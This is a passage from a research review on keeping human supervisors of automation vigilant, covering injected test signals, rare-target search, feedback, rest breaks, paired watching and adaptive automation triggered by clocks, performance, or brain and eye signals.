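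To explain this result, Mackie and colleagues used a signal detection analysis, which showed that participants detected targets more efficiently and also had a lower threshold for reporting them. False alarms rose modestly, but participants quickly recognised and reported most of them as mistakes. The researchers judged the increase acceptable given the faster detection. False alarms would be more serious in a job where the first report stops a train or evacuates a terminal.

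Participants also spent significantly more time looking at the search display. This suggests that injected events can reduce complacency as well as counteract low prevalence, at least on a display that people can choose to ignore. Wilkinson's listeners had less opportunity to neglect their task in this way, because they could hear the tones wherever they looked.

The same experiments indicated that the benefit did not come simply from a higher signal rate. This agrees with Wilkinson's finding that extra signals without feedback did little. But the sonar treatment combined injected signals with feedback, so its success is evidence for the two together.

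### Rare targets in visual search

In the 2000s, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues began a separate line of research by asking whether people miss more targets just because targets are rare. Participants searched one picture after another for a target and answered "present" or "absent", so these experiments can separate the effect of rarity from that of a long, empty watch. In a simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

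*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a low prevalence of 1% to 30% and one near 50%. At low prevalence, people adopted a stricter criterion, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average, but the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt.

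Many attempts to remove the effect have failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Wolfe's group had more success when they inserted a short block of frequent targets halfway through a search for rare guns and knives. In this block, half the pictures contained a weapon and participants received feedback after each answer. Participants then caught more of the rare weapons in the main task, where they received no feedback. The block and the main task used different weapon images.

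A much older experiment supports the same conclusion. Colquhoun and Baddeley gave people a practice session in which either 18% or 2% of cases were signals. According to Reece, those who had practised with frequent signals detected more of them in the next session. A burst of signals seems to change how often people expect them, and the change lasts for a while after the burst ends.

Becker and colleagues reproduced the burst and compared it with artificial targets scattered through the work. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly distorted Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary trials twice, once with 50 additional trials that gave feedback and once without. Targets appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. For half the students, the additional trials came in one block, and half of them contained a target. For the other students, the additional trials were scattered at random,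 and all of them contained a target. Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary trials by similar amounts. Scattered targets suit an employer better because they interrupt work only briefly and produce a running record of each person's performance.

False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout. The researchers took this as a sign that sensitivity had improved, but with so few false alarms, a laxer criterion could produce the same pattern. Students also took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target, so an employer would pay for extra time on every harmless case.

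Their second experiment tested how closely artificial targets must resemble real ones. The 160 students searched for either a T or an O, and the experimenters varied the proportion of each letter among the artificial targets. When all the artificial targets were Ts, students found more real Ts but no more real Os. Detection of a letter improved most when it made up all the artificial targets, and improved somewhat even when it made up only a fifth.

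Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students and more crowded displays, helped to explain this. Artificial targets raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%. Students looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often among the artificial targets, and the share of displays in which they failed to look at a real target that was present fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not inspect more items before giving up, and they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

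Planting one kind of failure teaches people to look for that kind, so it helps an employer only if they know which failures to look for. Here, detection of the letter that had never appeared fell slightly, but the drop was not significant. A supervisor with only a few seconds for each case might well look for the rehearsed failures and neglect unfamiliar ones.

Injected events also look less effective when compared with other remedies than when compared with doing nothing. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did no better than double screening, in which two people examine each case.

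### Instructions and rewards as alternatives

An employer can also ask people to report more readily. Arrabito and colleagues describe an experiment in which Colquhoun told people doing a simulated sonar task either to report a target only when certain or to report anything that resembled one. Participants detected a substantially higher percentage of targets under the more lenient instruction. The instruction takes almost no effort to give, but it does not supply feedback or give anyone a reason to keep looking at the display.

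Experiments with rewards have had mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect of low prevalence. Williges told participants how common signals were and then varied the payoffs. Reece reports that prevalence changed their criterion but payoffs had no significant effect.

Bergum and Lehr offered trainees 20 cents for each lamp failure they caught and deducted 20 cents for each one they missed. These trainees outperformed the control group for the first 20 minutes, but not after that. In a further 90-minute session without payment, they began level with the control group and then fell significantly below it. Withdrawing rewards for detection may therefore leave people performing worse than if they had never been rewarded. Withdrawing injected events could have a similar effect if supervisors came to depend on them, but none of these experiments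 followed people for long after the artificial events stopped.

### Which ingredient does the work

The experiments most consistently support making artificial signals resemble real ones. Identical signals worked better than dissimilar ones in Wilkinson's experiment, conspicuous false signals failed at Fort Bliss, and an artificial T did not improve detection of an O. Reece's slightly longer lines worked, so an exact copy is not essential. The artificial event has to make people perform the same inspection that would reveal a real one.

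The experiments produced different findings about feedback. Wilkinson's artificial signals helped little without it. Becker and colleagues concluded from a fourth experiment that artificial targets helped by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone. The findings probably differ because the tasks did. Someone who finds a T among Ls knows it is a T, and so learns that targets are common without being told. Listeners can't be sure whether a tone was an eighth of a second short, so they need feedback to learn how common targets are. Many real jobs resemble the tone task, including reading a faint shadow on a scan or judging whether a car is braking late.

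Feedback on ordinary cases can do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter criterion was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. When the feedback is nearly always that there was no target, people learn how rare targets are. In Song and Wolfe's road-hazard task, low prevalence made people less willing to report hazards, but only when they received feedback.

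This matters for deciding which jobs need injected events. A baggage screener rarely learns whether clearing a bag was right. The supervisor of an automated car sees within seconds that not intervening was right, because nothing happens, and this repeats thousands of times. The experiments therefore suggest that prevalence should affect the car's supervisor more, although none of these studies compared the two jobs directly.

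Feedback given only on artificial events avoids the problem because it keeps reminding people of targets. Schwark and colleagues produced a similar effect by falsely telling participants that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. Participants became more willing to report targets and found more of them. False feedback would be hard to defend in a real workplace, where people need to know how well they are doing.

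Researchers also dispute whether feedback works by informing people or by motivating them, and *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* (Diaz and Hancock, 2025) cites evidence for both. Loeb and Schmidt found in 1963 that feedback helped keep people's responses from slowing even when it was unrelated to what they had done, which suggests that it motivated them. Other experiments suggest that people learn from feedback, because its benefit carried over from training to later tests.

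To separate the two, Diaz and Hancock had students watch two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and press a key when the digits were equal or differed by one. Some students saw their response time and whether they had scored a hit, a miss or a false alarm. Others saw a smiling or an angry face. Three comparison groups saw a neutral face, the word "Saved" or nothing. Among the 119 students in the analysis, only those shown their response times and results responded faster than the group shown nothing. No kind of feedback improved accuracy.

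The researchers concluded that feedback works through the information it gives, but their evidence is thin. The groups reported similar levels of motivation afterwards, so the faces may not have motivated anyone. Detection also improved during the half hour, so there was no decline for feedback to prevent. At Fort Bliss, visits from an officer who pointed out missed signals raised detection significantly, while the coloured indicator did not. Trainees learned what they had missed in both cases, so the difference suggests that it matters who is watching. An employer who plants events and reviews the scores provides both information and supervision.

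A higher rate of events seems to help mainly when people can recognise the events as real targets. In the lamp experiments, the rate had only a small effect. People detected signals better at 24 an hour than at 6 in one comparison, but most other comparisons showed no difference. The effect was large in visual search, where target prevalence ranged from 1% to 50% and targets were usually unmistakable once found.

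### From one-hour sessions to working watches

Sonar operators keep watch for 2 to 3 hours on helicopters and 8 to 12 hours on ships and submarines, according to Arrabito and colleagues, and days or weeks can pass without a target. Wilkinson's participants, by contrast, had a real signal every seven or eight minutes, and the students who looked for a T had one in every tenth display.

Most participants were also new to the task, so some of the apparent improvement in vigilance may be learning. Artificial signals with feedback are a form of practice, and practice alone can remove the decrement. In another of Reece's experiments, people who listened for faint differences between sounds got worse during each session on the first three days, but held steady on the fourth and fifth. Each group had only four people. An experienced supervisor might gain less than a student, which makes the sonar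 experiment with trained operators especially valuable. Bergum and Lehr, however, saw no sign of learning in their simple lamp task, so practice is unlikely to explain every benefit.

The method could also become less effective over long service. Wilkinson planted five artificial signals for each real one. At the same rate of 40 artificial signals an hour, a supervisor who meets one real target in a 40-hour week would handle 1,600 of them for each real target, and would have good reason to assume that the next event was a test. The experiments measured whether and how fast people reported a target, but not whether someone who has passed thousands of tests still treats a real target as an emergency.

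## Laboratory experiments on rest, watch length and working in pairs

A rest break doesn't change the cases supervisors see, so it gives them no reason to suspect that the next event is a test. Bergum and Lehr tested breaks at Fort Bliss with the same ring of lamps they used for false signals. Forty trainees each watched the lamps for a total of 90 minutes. Half worked straight through, and the other half left the booth for 10 minutes after each of the first two half hours. Lamps failed 24 times an hour.

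Trainees who took breaks caught about as many failures in the last half hour as in the first. Those who worked straight through caught markedly fewer after the first half hour and did not recover. Results were similar for another 40 trainees who did the same watch with only 6 failures an hour, or about one lamp in 2,400. Both times, rest improved detection by a statistically significant amount but did not improve response times.

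The scores are averages over half an hour, so they would not show whether a trainee returned alert and faded within ten minutes. Bergum and Lehr also did not report false alarms, so it is unclear whether rest preserved trainees' ability to see the failures or their willingness to report them. They suspected that shorter breaks would work as well but did not test any.

In a separate experiment, 20 trainees were told that the watch would last 135 minutes and were allowed to keep a timepiece. Their detection rate rose by 18% between the fourth period and the last, while the rate for 20 trainees without that information did not change. However, the informed group had been doing worse in the middle of the watch, and the late rise only brought them level with the other group. Knowing when a watch will end may encourage people to make less effort until the end is near.

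### A second watcher or a visiting officer

Pairs who could discuss the lamps kept detection high for 90 minutes without rest, while detection by people working alone declined after the first half hour. Bergum and Lehr scored each pair as a unit, which explains part of this advantage. If two people each miss 30% of failures and their misses are independent, only 9% of failures will be missed by both, even if working together makes neither person more attentive.

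In two more experiments, each with 40 trainees, partners could talk about anything except the lamps and were scored separately. Partners did not do significantly better than people working alone, at either 24 or 6 failures an hour, but their scores tended to be similar to each other's, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.77. The experimenters ruled out cheating after listening in and checking the pattern of responses. They suspected that some partners kept each other alert through competition or just conversation.

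This similarity reduces the protection a second watcher gives. Suppose each partner misses 10% of failures in half the pairs and 50% in the other half. The average person still misses 30%, but the pairs miss 13% on average, not 9%. An employer might do better to split up two weak watchers.

Visits from a superior greatly reduced errors. Trainees watched alone for 135 minutes, and a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited some of them about four times. The visitor entered when no failure was due, stayed until at least one had occurred, and pointed out any that the trainee missed. Visited trainees made little more than a third as many errors as the others, and the effect did not differ significantly between the colonel and the sergeant. Detection still fell during the watch in both groups. The gap in detection between the groups in the final period was 46%, wider than the gap produced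 by rest, although the rest experiment used a shorter watch and more frequent failures.

The experimenters told the comparison group to make themselves comfortable and do anything that did not interfere with the watch, which may explain some of this gap. Each visited trainee also had a superior in the booth for at least 4 of the 27 failures, and people probably watch more closely when a colonel is beside them. Even so, four visits in more than two hours take much less staff time than a second full-time watcher.

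Bergum and Lehr then combined the three most effective methods in a 150-minute watch with 12 failures an hour. One group of trainees worked alone, with visits and breaks. The other three worked in pairs, one with visits, one with breaks and one with both. Detection declined only slightly in every group. Pairs with visits but no breaks did best, followed by pairs with both. The differences between the four groups were not significant, so breaks gave no measurable benefit to pairs who received visits.

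This was a poor test of rest because partners took their breaks in turn, leaving only one person on watch during each break. The researchers put this time at 40% of the session in total, although four ten-minute breaks for each partner would come to just over half.

An employer with two people for each post can have them watch together or take turns. Suppose each person misses 20% of target events when rested and 40% when tired, and taking turns keeps them rested. Two tired people watching together would miss 16% of events if their misses were independent, which is better than the 20% they would miss by taking turns. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, the tired pair would miss about 23%, and taking turns would be better.

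### What people do during a break

Workers who rotate off a task often move to another screen rather than rest. Helton and Russell tested how much relief a change of task gives. In their first experiment, 266 students watched small ovals flash on a screen, 50 a minute, and pressed a key when one appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of 20. They were then interrupted for about a minute and three-quarters. Some students rested while messages showed the time left, others looked for the letter O among Ds and reversed Ds, and a third group continued with the ovals.

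The researchers measured sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose by 0.016 after rest, but fell by 0.024 after the letter task and by 0.025 after more of the oval task, so switching to another monitoring task was no better for sensitivity than carrying on. Switching did help with speed, as responses slowed by 33 milliseconds after the letter task and by 70 after more of the oval task. After rest, they slowed by 18 milliseconds.

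The second experiment, with 521 students, doubled the time before the interruption to about three and a half minutes and added two memory tasks. In one, students saw four letters and then judged whether a single letter had been among them. The other tested memory for the positions of three dots.

| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time |
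|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Looking for the letter O | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Sensitivity rose significantly only among students who rested, to slightly above the average at the start of the experiment (0.900), and fell significantly only among those who continued. The letter task prevented further loss this time but did not restore the sensitivity students had already lost. If the same is true of longer watches, moving a supervisor to a similar screen is at best a partial substitute for a break, and a different kind of work should help more.

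The order of the results supports resource theory less strongly than Helton and Russell suggest. The theory predicts that the more an activity has in common with watching the ovals, the less it should help, which allows only 2 of the 120 possible orders. The observed order was one of these two, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. But almost any theory would put continuing last, and the first experiment had already shown that rest was best. With those two places fixed, the other three activities would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in three.

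The experiments by Ralph and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, showed less difference between rest and a change of task. Chen and colleagues had students press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, one group watched a three-minute film of landscapes, and another did the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore its meaning.

A model fitted to the students' errors and response times suggests that the two breaks preserved accuracy in different ways. After the film, students gathered evidence for withholding a response to a 3 about as quickly as before. After the Stroop task, students gathered it more slowly, as did those with no break, but the Stroop group also required more evidence before deciding. Greater caution, rather than recovered attention, may therefore have preserved their accuracy. The groups were small, so this explanation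 needs testing with more students.

### Whether a few seconds are enough

If very short interruptions worked, employers could keep people alert without finding anyone to replace them. In 2011, Ariga and Lleras proposed that people get used to the goal of a task and stop actively pursuing it, and that briefly dropping the goal and taking it up again prevents this. In their experiment, observers had to remember some digits while doing a visual vigilance task. Performance declined steeply among observers who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who also had to recall them occasionally during the task. In a University of Illinois news release, Lleras recommended brief breaks during long tasks, such as studying for an exam or doing taxes.

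The experiment doesn't fully support the advice, because its observers switched to a memory test and back without any time off. Helton and Russell tried to confirm the effect in 2012 with 498 people. Some made brief task switches, some received cues that carried no information, and others did the vigilance task without either. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed to a similar extent in every group. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, favoured the conclusion that neither interruption helped. In 2014 Ross, Russell and Helton found that a brief switch of goals did not reverse the decline, while a one-minute rest did, but only if it came early in the task.

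A Canadian study of ways to keep drone operators attentive also tested interruptions without rest. *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (Aghaei, Burns and Morita, 2011) reports its first phase, which had 98 participants. For 40 minutes, half of them listened to bursts of noise and half watched a bar flash on a screen. The signals came 40 times a minute, and participants had to report the 2.5% that were shorter than the others. After 30 minutes, some participants took a five-minute break outside the room. Others kept working and felt vibrations from a belt after either 30% or 70% of the signals.

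The vibrations did not improve detection in either task, although a pilot study with 32 people had given more promising results. Some participants could hardly feel the vibrations by the end, so stronger ones might have worked better. The vibrations also did not signal anything, and the experimenters had told participants to ignore them, so the result is not evidence against an attention alert that tells a driver to look up.

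Rest significantly increased the share of signals that listeners caught. Detection also rose after the break in the visual task, but the benefit of rest was not significant. Each group had only 11 to 14 people, too few to conclude that rest does not help people who watch a screen.

### How long the benefit lasts

An experiment with 71 students and staff at a university in Singapore compared breaks of 1, 5 and 10 minutes. Participants listened for tones that became quieter at the end, in three 15-minute blocks separated by breaks. The first break reduced the estimated response time from 501 to 448 milliseconds. Responses initially sped up more after a ten-minute break than after shorter ones, but then slowed more steeply than after a one-minute break. After breaks of any length, participants had slowed to their pre-break speed within about five to seven minutes on average. Break length did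 not affect the share of targets they caught, which continued to fall from block to block.

The estimates of five to seven minutes are rough, because the researchers fitted straight lines to each person's responses and individuals varied widely. The estimates also concern response speed, whereas rest at Fort Bliss preserved detection for half an hour on average but did not speed up responses. The two results therefore do not directly contradict each other.

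Rules for breaks have to set how long the watch lasts, how long the break lasts and what people do during the break. The experiments combined these in different ways.

| Experiment | Watch before first break | Break | Activity | Result after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergum and Lehr | 30 min | 10 min | Rest | Detection stayed high over the next 30 min |
| Helton and Russell, second experiment | 3.5 min | 1.8 min | Rest | Sensitivity recovered fully over the next 1.8 min |
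| Aghaei and colleagues | 30 min | 5 min | Rest | Detection improved for listeners over the next 10 min |
| Chen and colleagues | About 13 min | 3 min | Film or Stroop task | Accuracy held over the next 13 min or so |
| Singapore experiment | 15 min | 1, 5 or 10 min | Rest | Speed recovered, then faded within about 7 min |

None of these five experiments compared different lengths of watch before the first break. A rule that people must stop after 20 minutes rather than 30 therefore rests on how soon detection usually declines. There is also little evidence for any particular length of break. Ten minutes worked at Fort Bliss and less than two minutes worked for the students who watched ovals, but the students had been watching for only three and a half minutes.

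Break length greatly affects staffing. The Fort Bliss schedule of 30 minutes on and 10 off requires four people to cover three posts. Mackworth's schedule of 30 minutes on and 30 off requires six people for the same three posts.

Jagacinski (2026), in *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration*, notes that a simple break can restore performance almost completely in a short laboratory task but may be less effective in very long tasks, such as long-distance flights. He cites research in which performance declined only after two to four hours of a sonar-like task, or after several successive days of driving seven to nine hours a day.

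### The missing cost of handover

People in these experiments could resume after a rest without catching up on what they had missed, because each lamp, oval or tone was unrelated to the one before, and in most of the experiments the task stopped during the rest. When trainees at Fort Bliss took turns to rest, the partner coming back needed no briefing. But an operator returning to a control room has to find out which alarms colleagues have dealt with and which pump is under repair. Researchers have tested ways of passing on such information in hospitals, but the experiments on rest did not measure the time and effort it takes.

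Shorter watches require more handovers, and so more time spent catching up. Covering a post for eight hours takes 15 handovers with half-hour watches and 23 with 20-minute watches, the usual limit for airport X-ray screeners. If each person needs five minutes to catch up, then with 20-minute watches the person on duty will not yet know the full state of the process for nearly two of the eight hours. Those five minutes would also use up most of the gain in response speed that the Singapore participants got from a break.

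## Simulator experiments on returning work to the human

Adaptive automation also involves handovers, but between a person and a machine. The system measures something, such as the elapsed time or the direction of the supervisor's gaze. When the measurement meets a stated trigger, the system gives the supervisor a task to do by hand for a while, then takes it back and starts measuring again. In the self-driving test car, a camera might record that the supervisor has hardly looked at the road for the past minute. The car would sound a warning, return the steering to the supervisor for ten minutes and then resume steering.

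Much of the early research aimed to take work away from busy people, not return it to them. In the early 1990s the US Navy funded research on automation that would take over tasks as a fighter pilot's workload rose. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from this research. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar idea on 12 student air traffic controllers. The system used brain signals to detect overload, and it gave help mostly when the work was demanding. Supervisors of reliable automation usually have too little to do, so success in relieving busy people does not show that returning work would keep these supervisors attentive.

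### What can trigger a change

Each trigger depends on different information and can fail in its own way.

| Trigger | Information required | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | How long people usually monitor well | Interrupts people who are doing well, and comes too late for those who are not |
| Critical event or high-risk phase | Which situations are dangerous and when they begin | Misses dangers nobody listed, and may add work when the person is busiest |
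| Performance | Recent hits, misses and response times | Has little to score when failures are rare, and reacts only after a lapse |
| Workload model | How combinations of tasks affect a typical person | Ignores individual differences and unforeseen combinations |
| Brain or eye signals | How each person's signals relate to their attention | May respond to changes that do not affect detection |

A clock is the easiest trigger to build. The Navy researchers classed a fixed schedule as a simple model, because it relies on a prediction that people will be monitoring badly by a certain time. More elaborate models predict, for example, that two tasks will interfere if both need the same mental resources.

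Performance triggers are hard to use in supervision. If the automation fails once a month, the system has almost nothing to score, and the first miss it records may be the one that causes an accident. Injected events would provide more frequent scores, so a performance trigger may have to depend on them.

In the Navy's version of a critical-event trigger, the sudden appearance of a hostile aircraft would make the automation start defensive measures. A designer could use the same trigger to give work to the human instead. Either way, the trigger does not depend on how busy or attentive the person is.

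Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found that triggers based on the person's state had the largest benefits, followed by event triggers. Performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and in some experiments they left people more tired and anxious. This ranking is only a rough guide because it compares experiments with different tasks, including several in which automation helped people through surges of work.

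### Ten minutes of manual control

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better at monitoring afterwards. Participants did three 30-minute sessions with the same flight tasks as Parasuraman's 1993 experiment on complacency. Automation monitored the engine gauges but sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants had to catch while doing the other tasks by hand.

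In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes. In another group, people took over only if their detection so far had fallen below a set standard. The control group's gauges stayed automated throughout. All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both adaptive groups caught significantly more, even though the gauges were automated again.

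Morrison's report gives percentages for an experiment of the same design with 18 non-pilots. They caught about 35% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes after the manual period, the two adaptive groups caught about 62%, compared with about 30% for the control group. This advantage shrank over the remaining half hour. Even 62% was lower than the roughly 75% that people detected in a related experiment when they monitored the gauges by hand.

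Experienced pilots also monitored better after ten minutes of manual control, although they started from a higher level. In a further two-hour experiment, non-pilots took over the gauges twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between. Their detection was better after the manual periods than before the first one, so repeating the treatment seems to prolong the benefit. The researchers tested only one interval, but suggested that employers could choose theirs according to the detection rate they need.

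Both adaptive groups improved by about the same amount, but this is only weak evidence that a fixed schedule works as well as an individual trigger. The standard for the performance group was 57%, far above the average detection rate of 35%, so most people in that group probably fell short and received the same ten minutes of manual control as everyone in the other group. An individual trigger would be more likely to show an advantage if many people in the group were still monitoring well.

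The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. During the manual period, participants had to find every malfunction, including those the automation would normally have handled. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version of the task with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, of which the automation missed two to seven. A correct response immediately returned the gauge's pointer to the centre, which gave participants feedback. If the later experiments used similar settings, the manual period was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, much like the one that helped people find rare weapons in simulated baggage. Ten minutes of steering on an empty road would not provide such a burst and might help less.

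No group had a rest or a different task instead of manual control, so the change of activity could also explain the improvement. The automation also missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, which is very unreliable by the standards of real machines.

Another of the 1992 experiments, with 24 adults, suggests that unchanging automation encourages complacency. For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the automation caught alternated between 56% and 88% every ten minutes. These participants were soon detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Participants whose automation had constant reliability did much worse, whether that reliability was high or low. It would not be sensible to make a machine less reliable to keep people alert, but periods of manual control can also interrupt a long run of unchanging automation.

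Avril, Cegarra and colleagues later ran a 90-minute test with a newer, open version of the flight software. They compared constant automation with automation that had planned manual periods, at four levels of reliability. Participants looked at constant automation less and less over time when it never failed, and more and more when it always failed. Planned manual periods greatly reduced both trends.

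This supports the 1996 finding only in part, because people can look at a display and still miss a failure, and when the automation never fails there is nothing to detect. The manual periods also reduced the growth in attention to automation that always failed, although looking at it more was sensible.

Gan and Gan's model implies that regular manual work might preserve skill as well as attention. None of the studies Johnson pooled measured skill over the long term, but two tested manual performance after a period of adaptive support. One found no difference from constant automation, and the other found a slight decline.

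### Whether the extra work has to be the automated task

An employer might get some of the same benefit by giving supervisors something else to do. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested this with 117 students who watched a 45-minute video simulating a drive in a partly automated car. Oncoming vehicles appeared about every two seconds, and participants had to press a key for the 5% or so that crossed the centre line. Eight times during the drive, a recorded voice asked one group a simple general-knowledge question, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A second group heard questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and a third heard no questions.

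Participants who answered general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other two groups, so they missed fewer than half as many. Their detection rate fell early in the drive and then held steady, while the other groups' rates kept falling into the third quarter. Responses slowed by similar amounts in all three groups, so the questions did not prevent all of the decline in performance.

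Neither the overload nor the underload theory of vigilance predicts this result by itself. If supervisors are overloaded, both kinds of question should have made detection worse. If they are underloaded, both should have helped, especially the road questions, which were more engaging. Mishler and Chen conclude that overload and underload both contribute. In their explanation, answering any question relieves boredom, but answering one about the road also uses the visual attention needed to spot hazards, so the two effects cancel out.

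The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure the two effects separately. The voice never asked a question while a hazard was present, so any competition for visual attention would have had to continue after the question ended to affect hazard detection. Participants in all groups also became less able to tell hazards from safe vehicles and more cautious about reporting hazards. Mishler and Chen take the first change as a sign of overload and the second as a sign of disengagement, but researchers dispute whether these measures can distinguish overload from disengagement.

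Earlier experiments they review suggest that the timing and type of task matter. A brief spoken conversation every 15 minutes improved truck drivers' performance in a simulator, and clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace prevented a decline among people monitoring air traffic. Continuous tasks that burdened memory made the decline worse.

A spoken question is much easier to introduce than a change of control, and it creates no doubt about who is steering. But it gives the supervisor no practice at the automated task. Participants in this experiment also found nearly all the hazards, so the results may not apply to jobs where people miss most failures.

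### Brain and eye signals as triggers

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested the complete loop on 14 professional air traffic controllers from Italy (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, 2019). Each controller supervised two simulated 45-minute periods of traffic at Munich airport. In one, automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, electrodes on the scalp recorded the controller's brain activity, and a computer turned the recording into a vigilance score. Every five minutes, the system set automation to high if the controller had mostly scored well and to low if not.

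To calibrate the score, the researchers had each controller monitor traffic for 15 minutes. They assumed that the controller was vigilant in the first five minutes but no longer in the last five, and trained a program to find which features of the brain signals separated these periods. Under low automation, controllers had to resolve conflicts between aircraft and answer questions about the traffic. The system also highlighted possible conflicts and aircraft that the controller had not looked at for some time.

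The average vigilance score fell by 49.9% between the first five minutes and the last with constant high automation, and by 21.4% with adaptive automation. The system classified controllers as having low vigilance 60% of the time with constant automation and 39% of the time with adaptive automation. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner under adaptive automation, but their reports of mind-wandering and workload did not differ significantly.

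The experiment does not show that the controllers became better at catching failures, because the researchers had no measure of performance that worked under full automation. Their main measure of success was the same score that triggered the changes. Because the program had learned only from people who were passively watching, higher scores during manual work might reflect the activity itself. The highlighting and questions may also have contributed, so even a real improvement might not have come from manual control. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, an Italian company.

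The experiment also did not test giving controllers the same amount of manual work at random or fixed times, a gap that Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge. Their results therefore cannot show that brain signals are a better trigger for returning manual work than a clock, which needs no electrodes or calibration.

Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, used brain signals to classify changes in professional controllers' vigilance with up to 84% accuracy. Accuracy was only slightly lower with two electrodes, which would be more practical at work. But an employer needs to know how well the signals predict missed failures. Better recording equipment would not settle that question, because a system could classify brain states accurately and still predict misses poorly.

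A trigger based on signals should also distinguish between kinds of inattention. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) separates engagement, the effort a person puts into a task, from arousal, the body's readiness to respond. A supervisor who is wide awake but thinking about something else may need something to do, while one who is falling asleep may need to be relieved.

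Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for eye movements that could distinguish the two states. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether the autopilot's changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The researchers assumed that long waits cause disengagement and that a long time on the task reduces vigilance.

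Participants responded more slowly after longer waits. Their eyes had also made fewer jumps around the display just before the change, with fewer but longer pauses. They blinked more often and for longer as the session went on. The researchers' statistical models imply about 10% fewer eye jumps after the longest wait than after the shortest, and about 60% more blinks in the last tenth of the session than in the first.

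These patterns are distinct on average, but they poorly predict what a person will do next. Eye movements in the seconds before a change predicted whether the response would be slow or fast with at most 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did not become less accurate or slower during the session, so a trigger based on blinking would have returned work to people who were still performing well. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of changes that participants did not respond to, although missed changes are the lapses that matter most in supervision.

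### The costs of moving control

Taylor (2013) notes in *What to Automate* that a change in the level of automation can temporarily reduce the operator's performance. In the other 1992 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 adults did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes. For most of them, automation then took over one task for ten minutes before returning it. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance after the return to manual control. But they averaged performance over the whole ten minutes, so the result would hardly reflect a lapse in the first few seconds, which is long enough for a car to hit a pedestrian.

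Frequent changes may be more harmful. In an experiment in Morrison's report, participants could automate the steering task for two minutes at a time, and did so 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. In other sessions, a computer made the changes on a schedule copied from another participant. Performance was worse with more changes, but the decline was smaller when participants chose when to make them. These results were preliminary, and people who were already struggling may have automated the task more often.

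Designers can limit the number of changes in automation by setting a minimum interval between them, such as the five minutes that Di Flumeri and colleagues used. A longer interval makes the system slower to react to a lapse. Letting supervisors choose when to take over could also make the changes less disruptive, but those who have stopped paying attention are least likely to realise that they need to take over.

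People can also lose track of who is responsible. In another of the Navy experiments, humans and automation shared the engine-monitoring task. Participants had to notice a malfunction and then work out whether they or the automation should deal with it. Sharing the task increased their workload and left them relatively unaware of how the automation was performing. Johnson warns of a similar problem when automation adapts unexpectedly, as the operator may not take over because they believe the machine will handle the problem. In the test car, the supervisor might leave the braking to the automation just after it has handed that task back.

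Handing over a whole task with a clear warning should reduce this confusion, and so should a display that always shows who has control. According to Morrison, returning to manual control was easier with displays that let people act directly on what they saw than with more complicated displays.

Returned work also takes attention from the person's other tasks. Participants in the 1992 experiment steered more accurately when automation handled the engine gauges or the fuel, so they would presumably lose that advantage when the task came back. The advantage shrank with practice, so an experienced operator might lose less, but a task returned during an emergency could still take attention the operator needs for the emergency itself.

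### Raising human involvement when the risk is high

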